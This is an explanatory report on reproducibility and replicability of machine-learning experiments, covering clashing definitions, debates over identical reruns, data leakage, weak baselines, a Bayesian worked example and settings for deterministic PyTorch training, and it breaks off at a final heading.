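# Replicability and Reproducibility of Machine-Learning Experiments

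## What is being repeated, and what the words mean

In a machine-learning experiment, researchers train a computer program on data and then measure how well it does its task. They publish thousands of these experiments a year, many to show that one method works better than another, and other researchers build on the reported numbers. Reproducibility, loosely defined, means that somebody can carry out an experiment again and get the same result. A second run can differ from the first in its machine, its chance events, its code, its data or the people running it, although repetition looks easier than in chemistry or psychology because the whole experiment runs on a computer and the program can be copied. Researchers have never agreed on which differences a reproducibility check should allow, or on what to call each kind of check.

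### The parts of one experiment

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a convolutional neural network, which scans an image with small filters, recognizes handwritten digits better than a linear classifier, which only weights the pixel values and adds them up. She tests both on MNIST, a public collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, each labelled with the correct digit. It has 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Odd Erik Gundersen, 2020) uses a similar comparison to divide an experiment into parts, and most of the parts described below come from that paper.

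The data are the images and their labels. Preprocessing is whatever happens to the images before a classifier receives them. The makers of MNIST, for instance, shifted each image to put the digit's centre of mass in the middle. The order of such steps may matter as much as the steps themselves, since, as Gundersen remarks, swapping two of them could change the result. He counts the data in two experiments as the same only if the preprocessing was exactly the same too.

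The code is what the researcher wrote herself: the two classifiers, the training procedure, and the script that runs everything in order. Its hyperparameters are the settings she chooses and the program does not learn, such as the number of passes through the training images. Training also involves chance, because the network starts from random weights and receives the images in shuffled order. A random-number generator produces the weights and the order, and the seed is the number that starts the generator and so determines both. The environment is everything else the program needs to run: the hardware and all the software the researcher did not write, such as the operating system, drivers, and libraries.

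Gundersen distinguishes three things that everyday speech calls "the result" of running a program. The outcome is the program's output, in this case 10,000 predicted digits from each classifier. The analysis is what the researcher computes from that output, say an error rate of 7.8% for the linear classifier and 0.90% for the network. The interpretation is the conclusion she draws, that the network classifies digits better. Gundersen uses the word "result" only for the interpretation.

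The outcome, the error rate and the conclusion do not always change together. If the network misreads 90 test images on the first run and 93 on the second, the outcome changes and the error rate rises from 0.90% to 0.93%, but the conclusion stands. If it misreads a different 90 images on the second run, the outcome changes but the error rate stays the same. If the experiment had instead compared this network with one whose error rate was 0.92%, the three extra errors would have reversed the conclusion.

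### Two ways of doing it again

An identical rerun repeats an experiment with the same code, data, software, hardware, settings and seed. It makes little difference who does it. Gundersen writes that when another team executes the same program on the same hardware, someone else has merely pushed the button, which he thinks has "little if any value". Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, take the same view of outsiders who rerun an experiment without examining whether it is correct. Both judgements concern how much a rerun should raise trust in the conclusion. Neither rules out other uses, such as confirming that the program produced the published number.

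Rerunning an identical experiment may not give an identical result. A program is deterministic if it gives the same output every time on the same machine with the same environment. Many training programs are not deterministic, partly because of how graphics processors do arithmetic. Ian Gent and Lars Kotthoff, who set out to store whole experiments in virtual machines (software copies of a computer) so that anyone could run them later, warned users to expect different results on every run, even on the same machine. Two outputs are bitwise identical if they agree in every bit, with no tolerance for rounding. Run-to-run variation is the spread of results over several runs when nothing is changed on purpose except perhaps the seed.

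In an independent reproduction, other investigators redo the experiment using what the original team shared and check whether they reach the same conclusion. A second team might read the paper on the digit classifiers, write its own network, download MNIST and train on its own machine. An error rate of 1.1%, where the paper had 0.90%, would still support the same conclusion as long as the network beat the linear classifier by a wide margin.

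This report follows Gundersen's definition, which later papers usually date to 2021. He defines reproducibility as "the ability of independent investigators to draw the same conclusions from an experiment", which they must do "by following the documentation shared by the original investigators".

Reproduction requires independent investigators, whereas Gundersen uses "repeatability" for the same investigators producing the same result again. Snelleman, Hoos and Gundersen (2026) adopt the definition in *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence* and require that the investigators have no conflict of interest with the original work and no access to information that only the original team holds. The second condition is probably harder to meet. A former colleague who remembers that the team inverted the images before training may have no conflict of interest, but she knows about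 a step that is not reported in the paper.

Documentation means any text, code or data the original authors share about the experiment. Gundersen sorts reproductions by what the second team works from: text only (R1), text and code (R2), text and data (R3) or all three (R4). Snelleman and colleagues retell a seventeenth-century case in which documentation was not enough. Christiaan Huygens had reported that water hung suspended in a vacuum. Robert Boyle's side, which had the only other machine capable of testing this, could not reproduce the effect from Huygens's account and eventually had to invite him to their laboratory.

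"Following" the documentation also means that the second team conducts the same experiment. Showing that convolutional networks beat linear classifiers on photographs of house numbers would support the broader idea behind the MNIST comparison, but it would not reproduce that comparison. Gundersen calls this corroborating a hypothesis, as opposed to reproducing an experiment. He holds that a reproduction adds trust in the experiment's conclusion but no new evidence for the hypothesis. That seems too strict, because a reader who doubted the first experiment has good reason to believe the hypothesis more after a successful reproduction. A team working from text alone may also collect new handwriting samples, which would ordinarily count as new evidence. The distinction still helps in deciding what a second team has to hold fixed.

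The last clause, "the same conclusion", requires the two experiments to agree in interpretation. If the original experiment supported a hypothesis, the second must support it too. Gundersen does not require the outcome or analysis to agree, though he grades a reproduction by how closely they do. The definition leaves open how much the numbers may differ before the conclusion is no longer the same.

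Because "reproducible" describes an ability, authors can call a result reproducible when nobody has tried to reproduce it. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) separates two questions: whether authors have presented their data and analysis clearly enough for someone to check the result, and whether a check confirms it. The report then uses "reproducibility" for both. A sentence such as "our results are fully reproducible" may therefore mean only that the code is online.

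### How the words clash

The computational use of "reproducibility" goes back to Jon Claerbout, a Stanford geophysicist who processed seismic recordings. His group complained in the Stanford Exploration Project's *Seismology on CD-ROM*, "After a time, authors are often unable to reproduce their own results!" In 1992 Claerbout and Karrenbach proposed electronic documents with a button in every figure caption that recalculates the figure from its data, parameters and programs. They wrote that judging reproducibility would then take no expertise, since "a clerk can do it".

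The experimental sciences already used the word differently. Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, quotes a chemistry textbook in which a student performs five titrations in quick succession with the same solutions and the same glassware. The spread of her five answers is the method's repeatability. If different staff do the titrations in different laboratories with different glassware, the spread, usually wider, is its reproducibility. The textbook relates the two as

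$$s_R^2 = s_r^2 + s_L^2$$

where $s_r$ is the repeatability standard deviation, $s_R$ the reproducibility standard deviation and $s_L^2$ the variance due to differences between laboratories. Both words name an amount of scatter in this usage, and reproducibility belongs to the looser conditions. For Claerbout it had meant recomputing the very same figure.

Chris Drummond (2009), in *Replicability is not Reproducibility*, urged machine learning to adopt the experimental scientists' usage, while arguing that exact copies of experiments have little value. "Reproducibility requires changes; replicability avoids them", he wrote. According to *Replicability or reproducibility?*, a paper on computational neuroscience, many authors in computational modelling then switched the two words. In 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the computer scientists' professional society, also took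 its definitions from the vocabulary of measurement, for the badges it gives to papers whose results others have checked. Four years later it swapped two of the definitions. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that a standards body had recommended bringing the terms into line with the rest of science. Steven Goodman and two colleagues had tried to avoid the dispute in 2016 by keeping the single word "reproducibility" and putting an adjective in front of it.

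| Author or body | Term | What must stay the same | What may, or must, change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claerbout and Karrenbach (1992) | reproducibility | data, parameters, programs, and the figures they yield | the person and the computer |
| | replicability (as later authors completed the pair) | the published description; results similar enough | the code, which is new |
| Drummond (2009) | replicability | everything | nothing |
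| | reproducibility | the result | everything else, and the more the better |
| Goodman and colleagues (2016) | methods reproducibility | procedures, data and tools | the person |
| | results reproducibility | procedures, as closely as possible | the study, which is a new and independent one |
| | inferential reproducibility | the conclusion | the study, or the analysis of its data |
| ACM, both versions | repeatability | team and setup | nothing |
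| ACM, to May 2020 | replicability | the authors' own code and other artifacts | the team |
| | reproducibility | the result | the team and all the artifacts |
| ACM, since May 2020 | reproducibility | the authors' own code and other artifacts | the team |
| | replicability | the result | the team and all the artifacts |
| National Academies (2019) | reproducibility | input data, code, methods, conditions of analysis | the person |
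| | replicability | the scientific question | the data, which are new; possibly methods and team |
| Gundersen | repeatability | investigators and experiment | nothing |
| | reproducibility, with no separate sense for replication | the experimental procedure and the conclusion | the investigators; possibly code, data, environment, outcome and analysis |

"Replicability" is the term with the most conflicting definitions. Drummond uses it for the strictest possible copy of an experiment, with every difference removed. Since 2020, ACM has used it for the loosest check on the list, in which a new team builds everything itself. If a stranger downloads the code for the digit comparison and runs it on her own laptop, Claerbout, the National Academies and Gundersen would say she has reproduced the result. Drummond would call it replication. ACM would also have called it replication until 14 May 2020,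 but would now call it reproduction.

ACM left existing badges unchanged when it revised its definitions, so readers need a badge's date to know what it means. A "Results Replicated" badge from 2019 means that another team got the result with the authors' own artifacts, while the same badge from 2021 means that a team got it without them. ACM promised to add links to the right version of the definitions on the citation pages of documents it had already badged. ETAPS, a group of European software conferences, bases its badges on ACM's newer definitions.

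By Desai and colleagues' count, Gundersen compared 34 definitions in the same way, asking which parts of the experiment each one holds fixed. His appendix is the fullest comparison of its kind, but it swaps the definitions of Goodman's "methods" and "results" labels and pairs two of ACM's terms with the wrong descriptions of the experimental setup.

Running new code on the original data is neither reproduction nor replication under the National Academies' definitions, because reproduction requires the original code and replication requires new data. Such checks are common in machine learning, where many experiments share a public dataset such as MNIST. Plesser describes a case in which a study's published code was incomplete or wrong, and an independent group wrote new code that recovered the original results. Patil and colleagues, who had drawn up precise mathematical definitions of the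 terms, wrote that the group had "reproduced" the results, which contradicted their own definition.

Snelleman and colleagues object to the National Academies' definition of reproducibility because it permits no variation in data or code. The objection is a little unfair about data, since the Academies have a separate word for studies with new data, but it holds for new code on old data. Gundersen's definition includes that case as an R3 reproduction, and it applies whether a stranger runs the original code on her laptop or writes her own. But the word then covers such a wide range of checks that a reader learns little from "reproduced" without also knowing what the second team worked from and how closely its findings agreed with the original ones.

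### Eight concerns under one name

The disagreement goes beyond what a second team may change. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) is a survey of 101 papers published since 2017, written for the 2025 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). It includes only papers that describe themselves as being about repeatability, reproducibility or replicability. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues sorted the papers into eight categories by main concern. They took three of the category names from ACM's current terms and coined or borrowed the rest.

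| Main concern | Question | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Model selection | How can one reliably tell which of several models is better? | 19.8% |
| Reproducibility | Can a different team get the results with the authors' code and data? | 16.8% |
| Replicability | Can a different team get them with different code, different data or both? | 15.8% |
| Meta and incentive | What encourages or discourages rigorous work? | 13.9% |
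| Repeatability | Can the authors get their own results again with their own code and data? | 12.9% |
| Maintainability | What goes wrong as people, code and data change over time? | 12.9% |
| Adaptability | Does the original code give similar results on new data? | 4.0% |
| Label and data quality | Are the labels consistent and mostly free of error? | 4.0% |

The three concerns that involve repeating an experiment and getting the same result account for 45.5% of the papers. The largest single group is about whether a comparison between models was sound. The digit experiment is such a comparison, so a critic who calls it irreproducible might mean that the code crashes, that a new implementation gives different numbers, or that the researcher tuned her network carefully but left the linear classifier at its default settings. An identical rerun would not address the third complaint, because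 it would repeat the same unfair comparison.

These shares are rough, since each paper counts only under its main concern, though many touch on several. The categories are also not entirely consistent. Raff and colleagues define adaptability in their table by what the original authors can do with their code on new data, but in their text by what a different team can do with it. Snelleman and colleagues cite the survey as showing that 45% of papers use the three R-words interchangeably, but the survey contains no such count. The figure may come from adding the three shares.

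From here on, "identical rerun" means what Drummond calls replicability and Gundersen calls repeatability, and "independent reproduction" means what Gundersen calls reproducibility. If outsiders run the original authors' code and data on a different machine, that is an independent reproduction of type R4, because the environment has changed. If the original authors run their own code on a new machine, that is neither, so it is described in plain words. "Replicability" and "repeatability" appear only where an author or a badge uses them, with the meaning explained.

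## Choosing which check to run

An identical rerun takes little effort once the original code and data are available, whereas re-implementing a complex method can take months. Researchers have argued since 2009 about whether identical reruns are worth doing.

### Drummond's argument

The argument began with *The Need for Open Source Software in Machine Learning* (Sonnenburg, Braun and colleagues, 2007), a position paper by sixteen machine-learning researchers. They complained that journals and conferences accepted papers too vague for anyone to repeat. Reproducibility, they wrote, "would be quite easy to achieve" if authors shared the full code. They also expected fairer comparisons between algorithms, quicker discovery of bugs, easier detection of fraud, and exposure of undocumented tricks, such as functions tuned to one processor's instructions.

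Drummond replied that running shared code again is not what scientists mean by reproducing a result. His example is the speed of light. In the 1670s Ole Rømer observed that the timing of the eclipses of Io, a moon of Jupiter, depended on where the Earth was in its orbit. He concluded that light takes time to travel, so it arrives later when it has farther to go. Many astronomers preferred to explain the timing by Jupiter's orbit and its effect on the planet's moons. In 1729 James Bradley reported small shifts in the apparent positions of stars that a finite speed of light could explain but parallax could not. That convinced most of the doubters. Nothing peculiar to Jupiter could explain Bradley's observations, whereas repeating Rømer's exactly would not have ruled out the rival explanation.

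Drummond generalized from this case, arguing that a second experiment supports an idea more strongly the more it differs from the first, so an identical rerun supports it least. The only use he could suggest for an exact copy was to check for fraud, by testing whether the experimenters had done what they reported. He thought fraud was too rare in machine learning to justify the effort, and he feared that routine checks would make researchers distrust one another.

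On an online forum for open-source machine-learning software, Tom Fawcett asked Drummond for an example from the field. Drummond chose semi-supervised learning, in which a classifier trains on both labelled and unlabelled data. Suppose a first experiment, using one algorithm and a few datasets, shows that the unlabelled data help. He wrote that running the same experiment again would add no support for the idea, but trying many other algorithms and datasets would.

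The argument applies only to successful repetitions. If a different algorithm gains nothing from unlabelled examples on different data, the original finding may be false, it may hold only for the first algorithm, or the second team may have made a mistake. A failed identical rerun has fewer possible causes. The argument also assumes that a bigger difference makes a better check, but a difference helps only if it rules out another explanation for the result. For example, rewriting a program in another language changes thousands of lines but can't rule out a flaw in the data.

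Drummond returned to the subject eight years later in *Reproducible research* (2017), after journals and funders had begun to ask for code. He changes his terms again, adopting his opponents' use of "reproducibility" for the strict copy. He keeps "replicability" for the same experiment on a fresh sample from the same source, and coins "retestability" for an experiment with deliberate changes. He argues that only retestability could be a gold standard for science, and that the strict copy is too weak even as a minimum. He also argues that overworked reviewers who must run code will check narrow technical points and read the paper less critically, while most of the submitted software will go unused. He still thinks open data and open-source software are worthwhile for other reasons.

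### The replies

Gaëlle Loosli and Stéphane Canu reported that they could not obtain the results Ivor Tsang and colleagues had published for a fast training method, and Tsang's side blamed the difference on the operating system. Sonnenburg and colleagues called the situation unsatisfactory, but Drummond thought that the public exchange had dealt with it and saw no benefit in having precise records of the original experiment. The exchange did not settle whether the operating system was to blame. Someone with those records could have tested this by repeating the original run exactly and then changing only the operating system.

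In *The Recomputation Manifesto*, Gent (2013) makes the general case for such records. He agrees that important advances should hold up under changed conditions, but argues that exact copies are still useful. His example is cold fusion, which two chemists claimed in 1989 to have produced at low temperature. If physicists could repeat the original experiments exactly, they could find the technical flaw or investigate whatever effect had misled the chemists. Drummond later used the same episode to argue that special safeguards are unnecessary, because many scientists tried to confirm the claim, failed, and soon rejected it without them. That kind of scrutiny works for a claim that would have changed the world's energy supply, but most machine-learning papers don't attract it. Gent argues that exact records matter most for experiments that people rarely repeat, because their flaws stay hidden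 longest.

In *Reproducible Research*, a blog post, the biostatistician Roger Peng (2012) answered an early version of Drummond's later paper point by point. He more or less accepted all of the objections but drew the opposite conclusion. He conceded that a rerun gives poor protection against fraud, since "it's easy to make the fraud reproducible". For him, the benefit of sharing is that anyone who wants to challenge a finding has the materials to do it. This is a good defence of shared documentation, but it hardly depends on rerunning the experiment.

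The blogger Neuroskeptic (2018), in *Is Reproducibility Really Central to Science?*, agreed with Drummond that several different methods give a hypothesis its strongest support. But Neuroskeptic objected that no amount of evidence supports a hypothesis if nobody can obtain that evidence again. Neuroskeptic's test is whether someone who correctly follows the same methods would confirm the result. A neural-network result could pass this test even if the program never gave exactly the same number twice, so the objection supports independent reproduction at least as much as identical reruns.

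The survey *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024) recounts that Lorena Barba called Drummond's 2009 paper "essentially flawed", but she was writing about his definitions. Others have agreed with him about the value of exact copies. In *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*, Raff and Farris (2022) start from the axiom that work is, at best, ineffective science if others can repeat it only with the authors' own code and data.

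### Sharing more and learning less

In *Improving reproducibility of artificial intelligence research to increase trust and productivity*, an essay for the OECD, Gundersen agrees with Drummond about the lowest-ranked check, in which someone else reruns the experiment on the original machine. Gundersen also ranks checks that keep less of the original setup. If the same code and data give the same output on a different computer, the second team has shown only that the result carries over to different computers. If the team writes all the code itself from the paper's text, collects new data and still reaches the same conclusion, it has shown that the result doesn't depend on the original code or data.

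*Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off in how much of the original material a team uses to reproduce a result. A team with the text, code and data (R4) is more likely to get the same result, but may repeat errors in those materials. Working from the text alone (R1) is harder, but success is stronger evidence for the original finding.

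Gundersen concludes that the less the original authors share, the more general a successful reproduction becomes. This generality depends on what the second team uses, so the original authors can share their code and a second team can still get a more general result by not using it. Gundersen also points out that full sharing lets investigators re-implement one part of an experiment while keeping the rest. In the digit comparison from the previous section, a second team could keep the original network, rewrite only the preprocessing, and see whether the network still performs better. If it doesn't, the team knows to examine the preprocessing. A team with only the text cannot work this way. One risk of sharing is that programmers who have read the original code may copy its mistakes without noticing.

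Corroboration is at the other end of the scale, where a different experiment supports the same idea. General relativity, for example, predicts that the Sun bends passing starlight and that galaxies act as lenses. Observations of each effect corroborate the theory, but neither set reproduces the other. In Gundersen's terms, Bradley corroborated the hypothesis that light has a finite speed but did not reproduce Rømer's result, and what Drummond calls reproducibility is mostly corroboration.

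Examining a paper's experiment and testing its claim with new experiments can lead to different conclusions. Unlabelled examples may well help classifiers in general even if the first paper to report this contained a bug. Later experiments would then support the claim and make the faulty paper look sound. An investigator who wants to know whether that paper's evidence was good has to examine its original experiment.

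Gundersen's OECD essay is less strict than his 2020 paper about whether a reproduction supports the hypothesis. In the essay, he writes that when new code and new data give the same results, "the hypotheses can be trusted more deeply".

### Errors that survive repetition

An identical rerun is least useful for catching mistakes in the program itself, because it repeats them. The best documented of these mistakes is data leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define it as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and what it predicts, caused by how researchers collected, sampled or preprocessed the data. The relationship is absent from the population the claim is about, so the measured performance is usually too good.

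They distinguish eight types in three groups:

- **Training and test data overlap.** The researchers have no separate test set, preprocess both sets together, use the test data to choose the model's input variables, or leave duplicates in both sets.
- **The model has information it should not have.** One study used a patient's blood-pressure drugs to predict whether the patient had high blood pressure.
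- **The test data do not represent the population of interest.** They may be older than the training data when the task is to predict the future, come from the same patients, or leave out the difficult cases.

In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. By May 2024 their running list, on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. The total is a poor guide to how common leakage is in any one field, because 156 of the papers come from one review of legal research, which found errors in all but 15 of the papers it examined. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that the count is a vast underestimate. This is plausible partly because most of the reviews covered only the text of papers, not the code. A more recent review, *Evaluating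 Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (Hossain, Kibria and Shahriar, 2026), checked research in that field for leakage.

Political scientists had reported that complex models, such as random forests, predict civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed 12 papers on civil war prediction. Four of the papers compared the two kinds of model and found the complex ones superior, and all four had leakage.

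David Muchlinski and colleagues had filled in missing values for the training and test data together, so a missing income figure for a country in the test set would be estimated partly from test data. If the estimate also used the column recording whether war broke out, the filled-in income would contain information about the outcome the models were meant to predict. Two more papers reused a dataset with its missing values already filled in, and the fourth gave its models proxies for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression.

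Rerunning those four analyses unchanged would have returned the same inflated figures. Kapoor and Narayanan found the errors by going through the code, and they say no one could have caught them by reading the papers. Their case is therefore a reason to share code rather than rely on identical reruns. It also explains their unusual definition, under which a finding is reproducible only if its code and data are available and the analysis is correct. Under Gundersen's definition, outsiders who repeated the faulty analysis on another machine and drew the same conclusion would have reproduced it.

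New code and new data do not remove every leak. A second team that follows the documentation will use the same input variables. If these include blood-pressure drugs, the model will also predict high blood pressure very well in newly recruited patients, and the reproduction will succeed. To find this error, somebody who knows the subject has to ask whether a doctor would have that information before making the diagnosis.

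Finding a leak does not prove that the conclusion is false. Roth (2026), in *Which leakage types actually matter?*, measured the effects of leakage across 2,047 benchmark datasets and concluded that two classes of leakage matter and one does not. The sensible next step is to correct the error, rerun the analysis and see how much of the gain remains, as in the civil-war study.

Repeating an experiment also won't reveal a weak baseline. The baseline is the existing method that a new method has to beat, and researchers can make the comparison too easy by choosing an outdated baseline or by tuning only their own method. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema, Paolo Cremonesi and Dietmar Jannach (2019) examined 18 neural-network methods for recommending items such as products and films, all from leading conferences. They could reproduce seven with reasonable effort.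 Six of those seven often lost to much simpler methods, such as recommending what similar users had liked, once the simpler methods were properly tuned.

Kevin Musgrave, Serge Belongie and Ser-Nam Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found a similar problem in metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together. Papers had reported large gains over several years, but under equal conditions the improvement was marginal at best. Both studies tested the methods of their time, so their percentages don't measure current ones, but the way they found the problem still applies. Rerunning the seven recommenders would have shown only that they worked as reported, and it took a new comparison with a well-tuned competitor to show that they were no advance.

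Finally, a program may not do what its paper says. The standard example is word2vec, a 2013 method that represents words as lists of numbers. Raff and Farris report that its code does not follow the steps described in its paper, and that nobody documented this publicly for six years. Many researchers studied the method in that time, but they used the released code or translated it directly into other programming languages, so their successful runs confirmed that the code worked without testing the procedure in the paper.

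Raff and Farris think the field might have learned more if the authors had never released the code. Others would have tried and failed to build the method from the text, and the authors would have had to correct the description. Raff and Farris admit they lack comparable evidence for this part of their argument, and the example can also support releasing code. Failed attempts would have shown that something was wrong, but researchers need the code to see exactly where it departs from the paper. They might also have abandoned a useful method.

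A second team that writes its own code and gets a different number from the published one cannot assume that the mistake is in the original work. Raff and Farris cite studies from the 1990s in which Les Hatton gave separately written versions of the same algorithm identical inputs and settings, and the outputs agreed to only one significant figure.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A paper reports that a new method beats an old one, and a reader considers five explanations, exactly one of which is true. She can have the same code rerun with the same seed and data, or have another team write new code and test the method on new data. Either check passes if the gain reappears.

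She gives the rerun a pass probability of 1 under four of the explanations, because the program will repeat its output whatever produced the gain. If the authors made the number up, their program will probably not produce it, so she puts the probability at 0.05. For the new implementation she allows 0.8 if the gain is true generally, since the second team may blunder or have bad luck, and much less otherwise. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each explanation $H_i$ after a pass:

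$$P(H_i \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}{\sum_j P(\text{pass} \mid H_j)\,P(H_j)}$$

For "true generally", the rerun gives $0.40 \times 1 / 0.981 \approx 0.41$ and the new implementation gives $0.40 \times 0.8 / 0.4264 \approx 0.75$.

| Explanation of the gain | Before any check | Chance that rerun passes | Chance that new code and data pass | After rerun passes | After new code and data pass | After new code and data fail |
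|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 2% | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.4% |
| Lucky seed | 18% | 1 | 0.2 | 18.3% | 8.4% | 25.1% |
| Bug or leakage | 20% | 1 | 0.15 | 20.4% | 7.0% | 29.6% |
| True only on that dataset | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | 20.4% | 9.4% | 27.9% |
| True generally | 40% | 1 | 0.8 | 40.8% | 75.0% | 13.9% |

A successful rerun gives the reader almost no additional reason to believe in the method, as Drummond and Gundersen would expect. It does cut the probability of fabrication from 2% to about 0.1%, but so does a successful new implementation.

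A failed rerun narrows down the causes more than a failed new implementation does. The new implementation has a 57% chance of failing, and if it does, three explanations have probabilities of 25% to 30% each, while fabrication remains unlikely. In this example, only a fabricated gain can fail the rerun. Real reruns also fail because of missing files or nondeterministic programs, so a failure does not prove fraud, but it leaves a short list of causes. If she does the rerun first and it passes, she can largely rule out fabrication if the new implementation then fails.

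The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose the second team writes new code but downloads the original dataset, and the flaw is a leak in that dataset. The chance of passing might then be 0.8 whether the gain comes from leakage or is real but holds only on that dataset. A pass would raise the probability of "true generally" to only 47%, so most of the benefit in the table came from the new data.

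How much a rerun tells the reader also depends on whether fraud is rare, as Drummond believes. If the reader had put fabrication at 30% and scaled the other explanations down in proportion, a successful rerun would raise "true generally" from 29% to 40%. Even this increase assumes that a rerun would expose the fabrication. As Peng pointed out, a forger who supplied a program written to produce the false number would pass every time. Other ways of detecting fabrication are discussed later.

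### Matching the check to the question

A paper usually makes several claims, and they may need different checks. *From Model Performance to Claim* (Kou, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a program that detects misinformation. Its developers report 95% accuracy, better than any earlier model, and also claim that it reduces the workload of human moderators. A second team measures only 85%, which casts doubt on the first claim, but finds that the program still reduces the workload, though by less than it would at 95%. Running the code on a test set could not have checked the workload claim.

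The table below takes one claim at a time and gives Gundersen's type of reproduction where one applies.

| Question | Check | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the authors' program produce the published number? | Identical rerun | Luck, bugs, leakage, weak baselines |
| Does the number depend on the original machine or its software? | Same code and data in a different environment (R4) | The same four |
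| Did a lucky seed produce the gain? | Same code and data with many new seeds | Bugs, leakage, weak baselines |
| Does the program do what the paper says? | Read the code against the text, or write new code from the text and run it on the original data (R3) | Flaws in the data or in the documented procedure |
| Does leakage inflate the result? | Trace the data through the code, correct any leak and run the analysis again | Whether the gain holds on other data |
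| Is the new method better than the old one, or only better tuned? | New comparison with equal tuning for both | Whether the advantage holds on other data |
| Does the result hold beyond the original dataset? | New data, with the original code (R2) or new code (R1) | Flaws in the documented procedure, including its choice of inputs and baselines |
| Is the general idea true? | Different experiments that test the same hypothesis (corroboration) | Whether the original experiment was sound |

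## Making a training run repeat exactly

Reproducing a training run's numbers exactly takes more than the original code and a seed. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, lists the factors that jointly determine a trained model, including the code, the data, the hyperparameters, the random numbers the program drew, the software down to the compiler, and the hardware down to the driver and the connections between devices. A change in any of them can change the weights, the numbers a network learns in training.

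### The procedure

The steps are much the same whatever software the experiment uses.

1. Compute a checksum of every data file, before and after preprocessing, and store it with the results. A checksum is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents. With a method such as SHA-256, changing a single bit of the file gives a different string.
2. Record the exact version of the code, normally as a commit in the version-control system Git. Keep the hyperparameters in a file that Git also tracks, and don't start a run while there are unsaved changes.
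3. Freeze the software. A lock file lists the exact version of every library, including those that other libraries need. A container also packs in the operating system's files. The graphics driver belongs to the host machine, so note its version separately.
4. Seed every random-number generator in the program.
5. Fix the order of the data. Sort the list of files, because two file systems may list the same folder differently, then seed the shuffling and keep the same number of data-loading processes.
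6. Turn on the deterministic mode of the machine-learning library.
7. Use the same model of processor and graphics processor (GPU), and the same number of them.
8. Run the program twice, each time from a fresh start. Log the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, at every step, and a checksum of the weights every hundred steps or so.
9. Compare the two logs. If they differ, find the first step at which they part.

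*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a program comes without finished machine code for a GPU, the driver generates that code as the program loads. Updating the driver can then change the last digits of a result even if the program hasn't changed.

The fresh start in step 8 guards against values left in memory by earlier work. This problem is common in notebooks, where researchers run pieces of code by hand in any order. Strnad, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2025), in *A Configuration-First Framework for Reproducible, Low-Code Machine Learning*, go further and run each stage of an experiment as a separate process. Their framework also stores code, data, settings and environment specifications under one version, so researchers can later tell which data went with which code.

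Steps 4 to 6 take only a few lines of code. The settings below come from the documentation for PyTorch, a widely used neural-network library (*Reproducibility*, 2026); NVIDIA's TAO training toolkit (*Deterministic Training and Reproducibility*); and vLLM, which runs large language models (*Reproducibility*).

| Setting | What it does | Documented by |
|---|---|---|
| `torch.manual_seed(0)` | Seeds PyTorch's generators on the processor and the GPU | PyTorch |
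| `random.seed(0)`, `np.random.seed(0)` | Seed Python's own generator and the global one in NumPy, a numerical library | PyTorch |
| `generator` and `worker_init_fn` in the data loader | Seed the shuffling and the processes that load data | PyTorch |
| `torch.backends.cudnn.benchmark = False` | Stops the program from choosing convolution routines by timing them | PyTorch |
| `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` | Selects deterministic routines and raises an error where none exists | PyTorch |
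| `CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG=:4096:8` | Makes NVIDIA's matrix-multiplication library deterministic | NVIDIA |
| `NCCL_ALGO=Ring` | Fixes the method by which several GPUs combine their sums | vLLM |

A program can be nondeterministic even with deterministic mode on. PyTorch normally stops with an error when it reaches an operation that has no deterministic version, but the programmer can choose to get a warning instead. NVIDIA does this in its toolkit so that existing training jobs keep working, and concedes that it therefore can't guarantee bit-for-bit repetition for every model. Two matching runs are better evidence of determinism than the setting is, but they may not reveal a fault that depends on the timing of parallel work and shows up only on a long run or a busy machine.

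A loss printed to four decimal places hides small differences between runs, so the log should keep every digit. Matching losses are weaker evidence of an exact repeat than matching weights, because each loss reduces millions of weights to one number. The checksum should cover only the weights rather than the saved file, which may also contain a date or a file name.

If two runs have the same weights at step 400 but different weights at step 500, the investigator restarts both from step 400. She can do this only if she saved the optimizer's state, the random-number generators' states and the position in the data along with the weights. She then compares the batches, losses and gradients at each step. If the batches differ, the cause is the data order. If the batches agree but the losses differ, the cause is in the forward pass, which computes the predictions. If the losses agree but the gradients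 differ, it is in the backward pass, which computes how to change each weight. According to PyTorch, three of its fast routines for attention, the operation that relates the words of a text to one another, are deterministic in the forward pass but not, by default, in the backward pass. Two runs of a network that uses them would have the same loss at the first step but might have different losses at the second.

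The same kind of search can also narrow down why results differ between machines. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) reports that AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts protein structures, gave different predictions on different types of chip even with the same seed. Its main network already received different numbers on each platform, so the cause had to be in an earlier part, where the program encodes its input and compares related protein sequences. The compiled programs for two generations of Google's chips also differed in that part, but it is still unknown which of those differences changes the numbers.

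### Why fixing the seed is not enough

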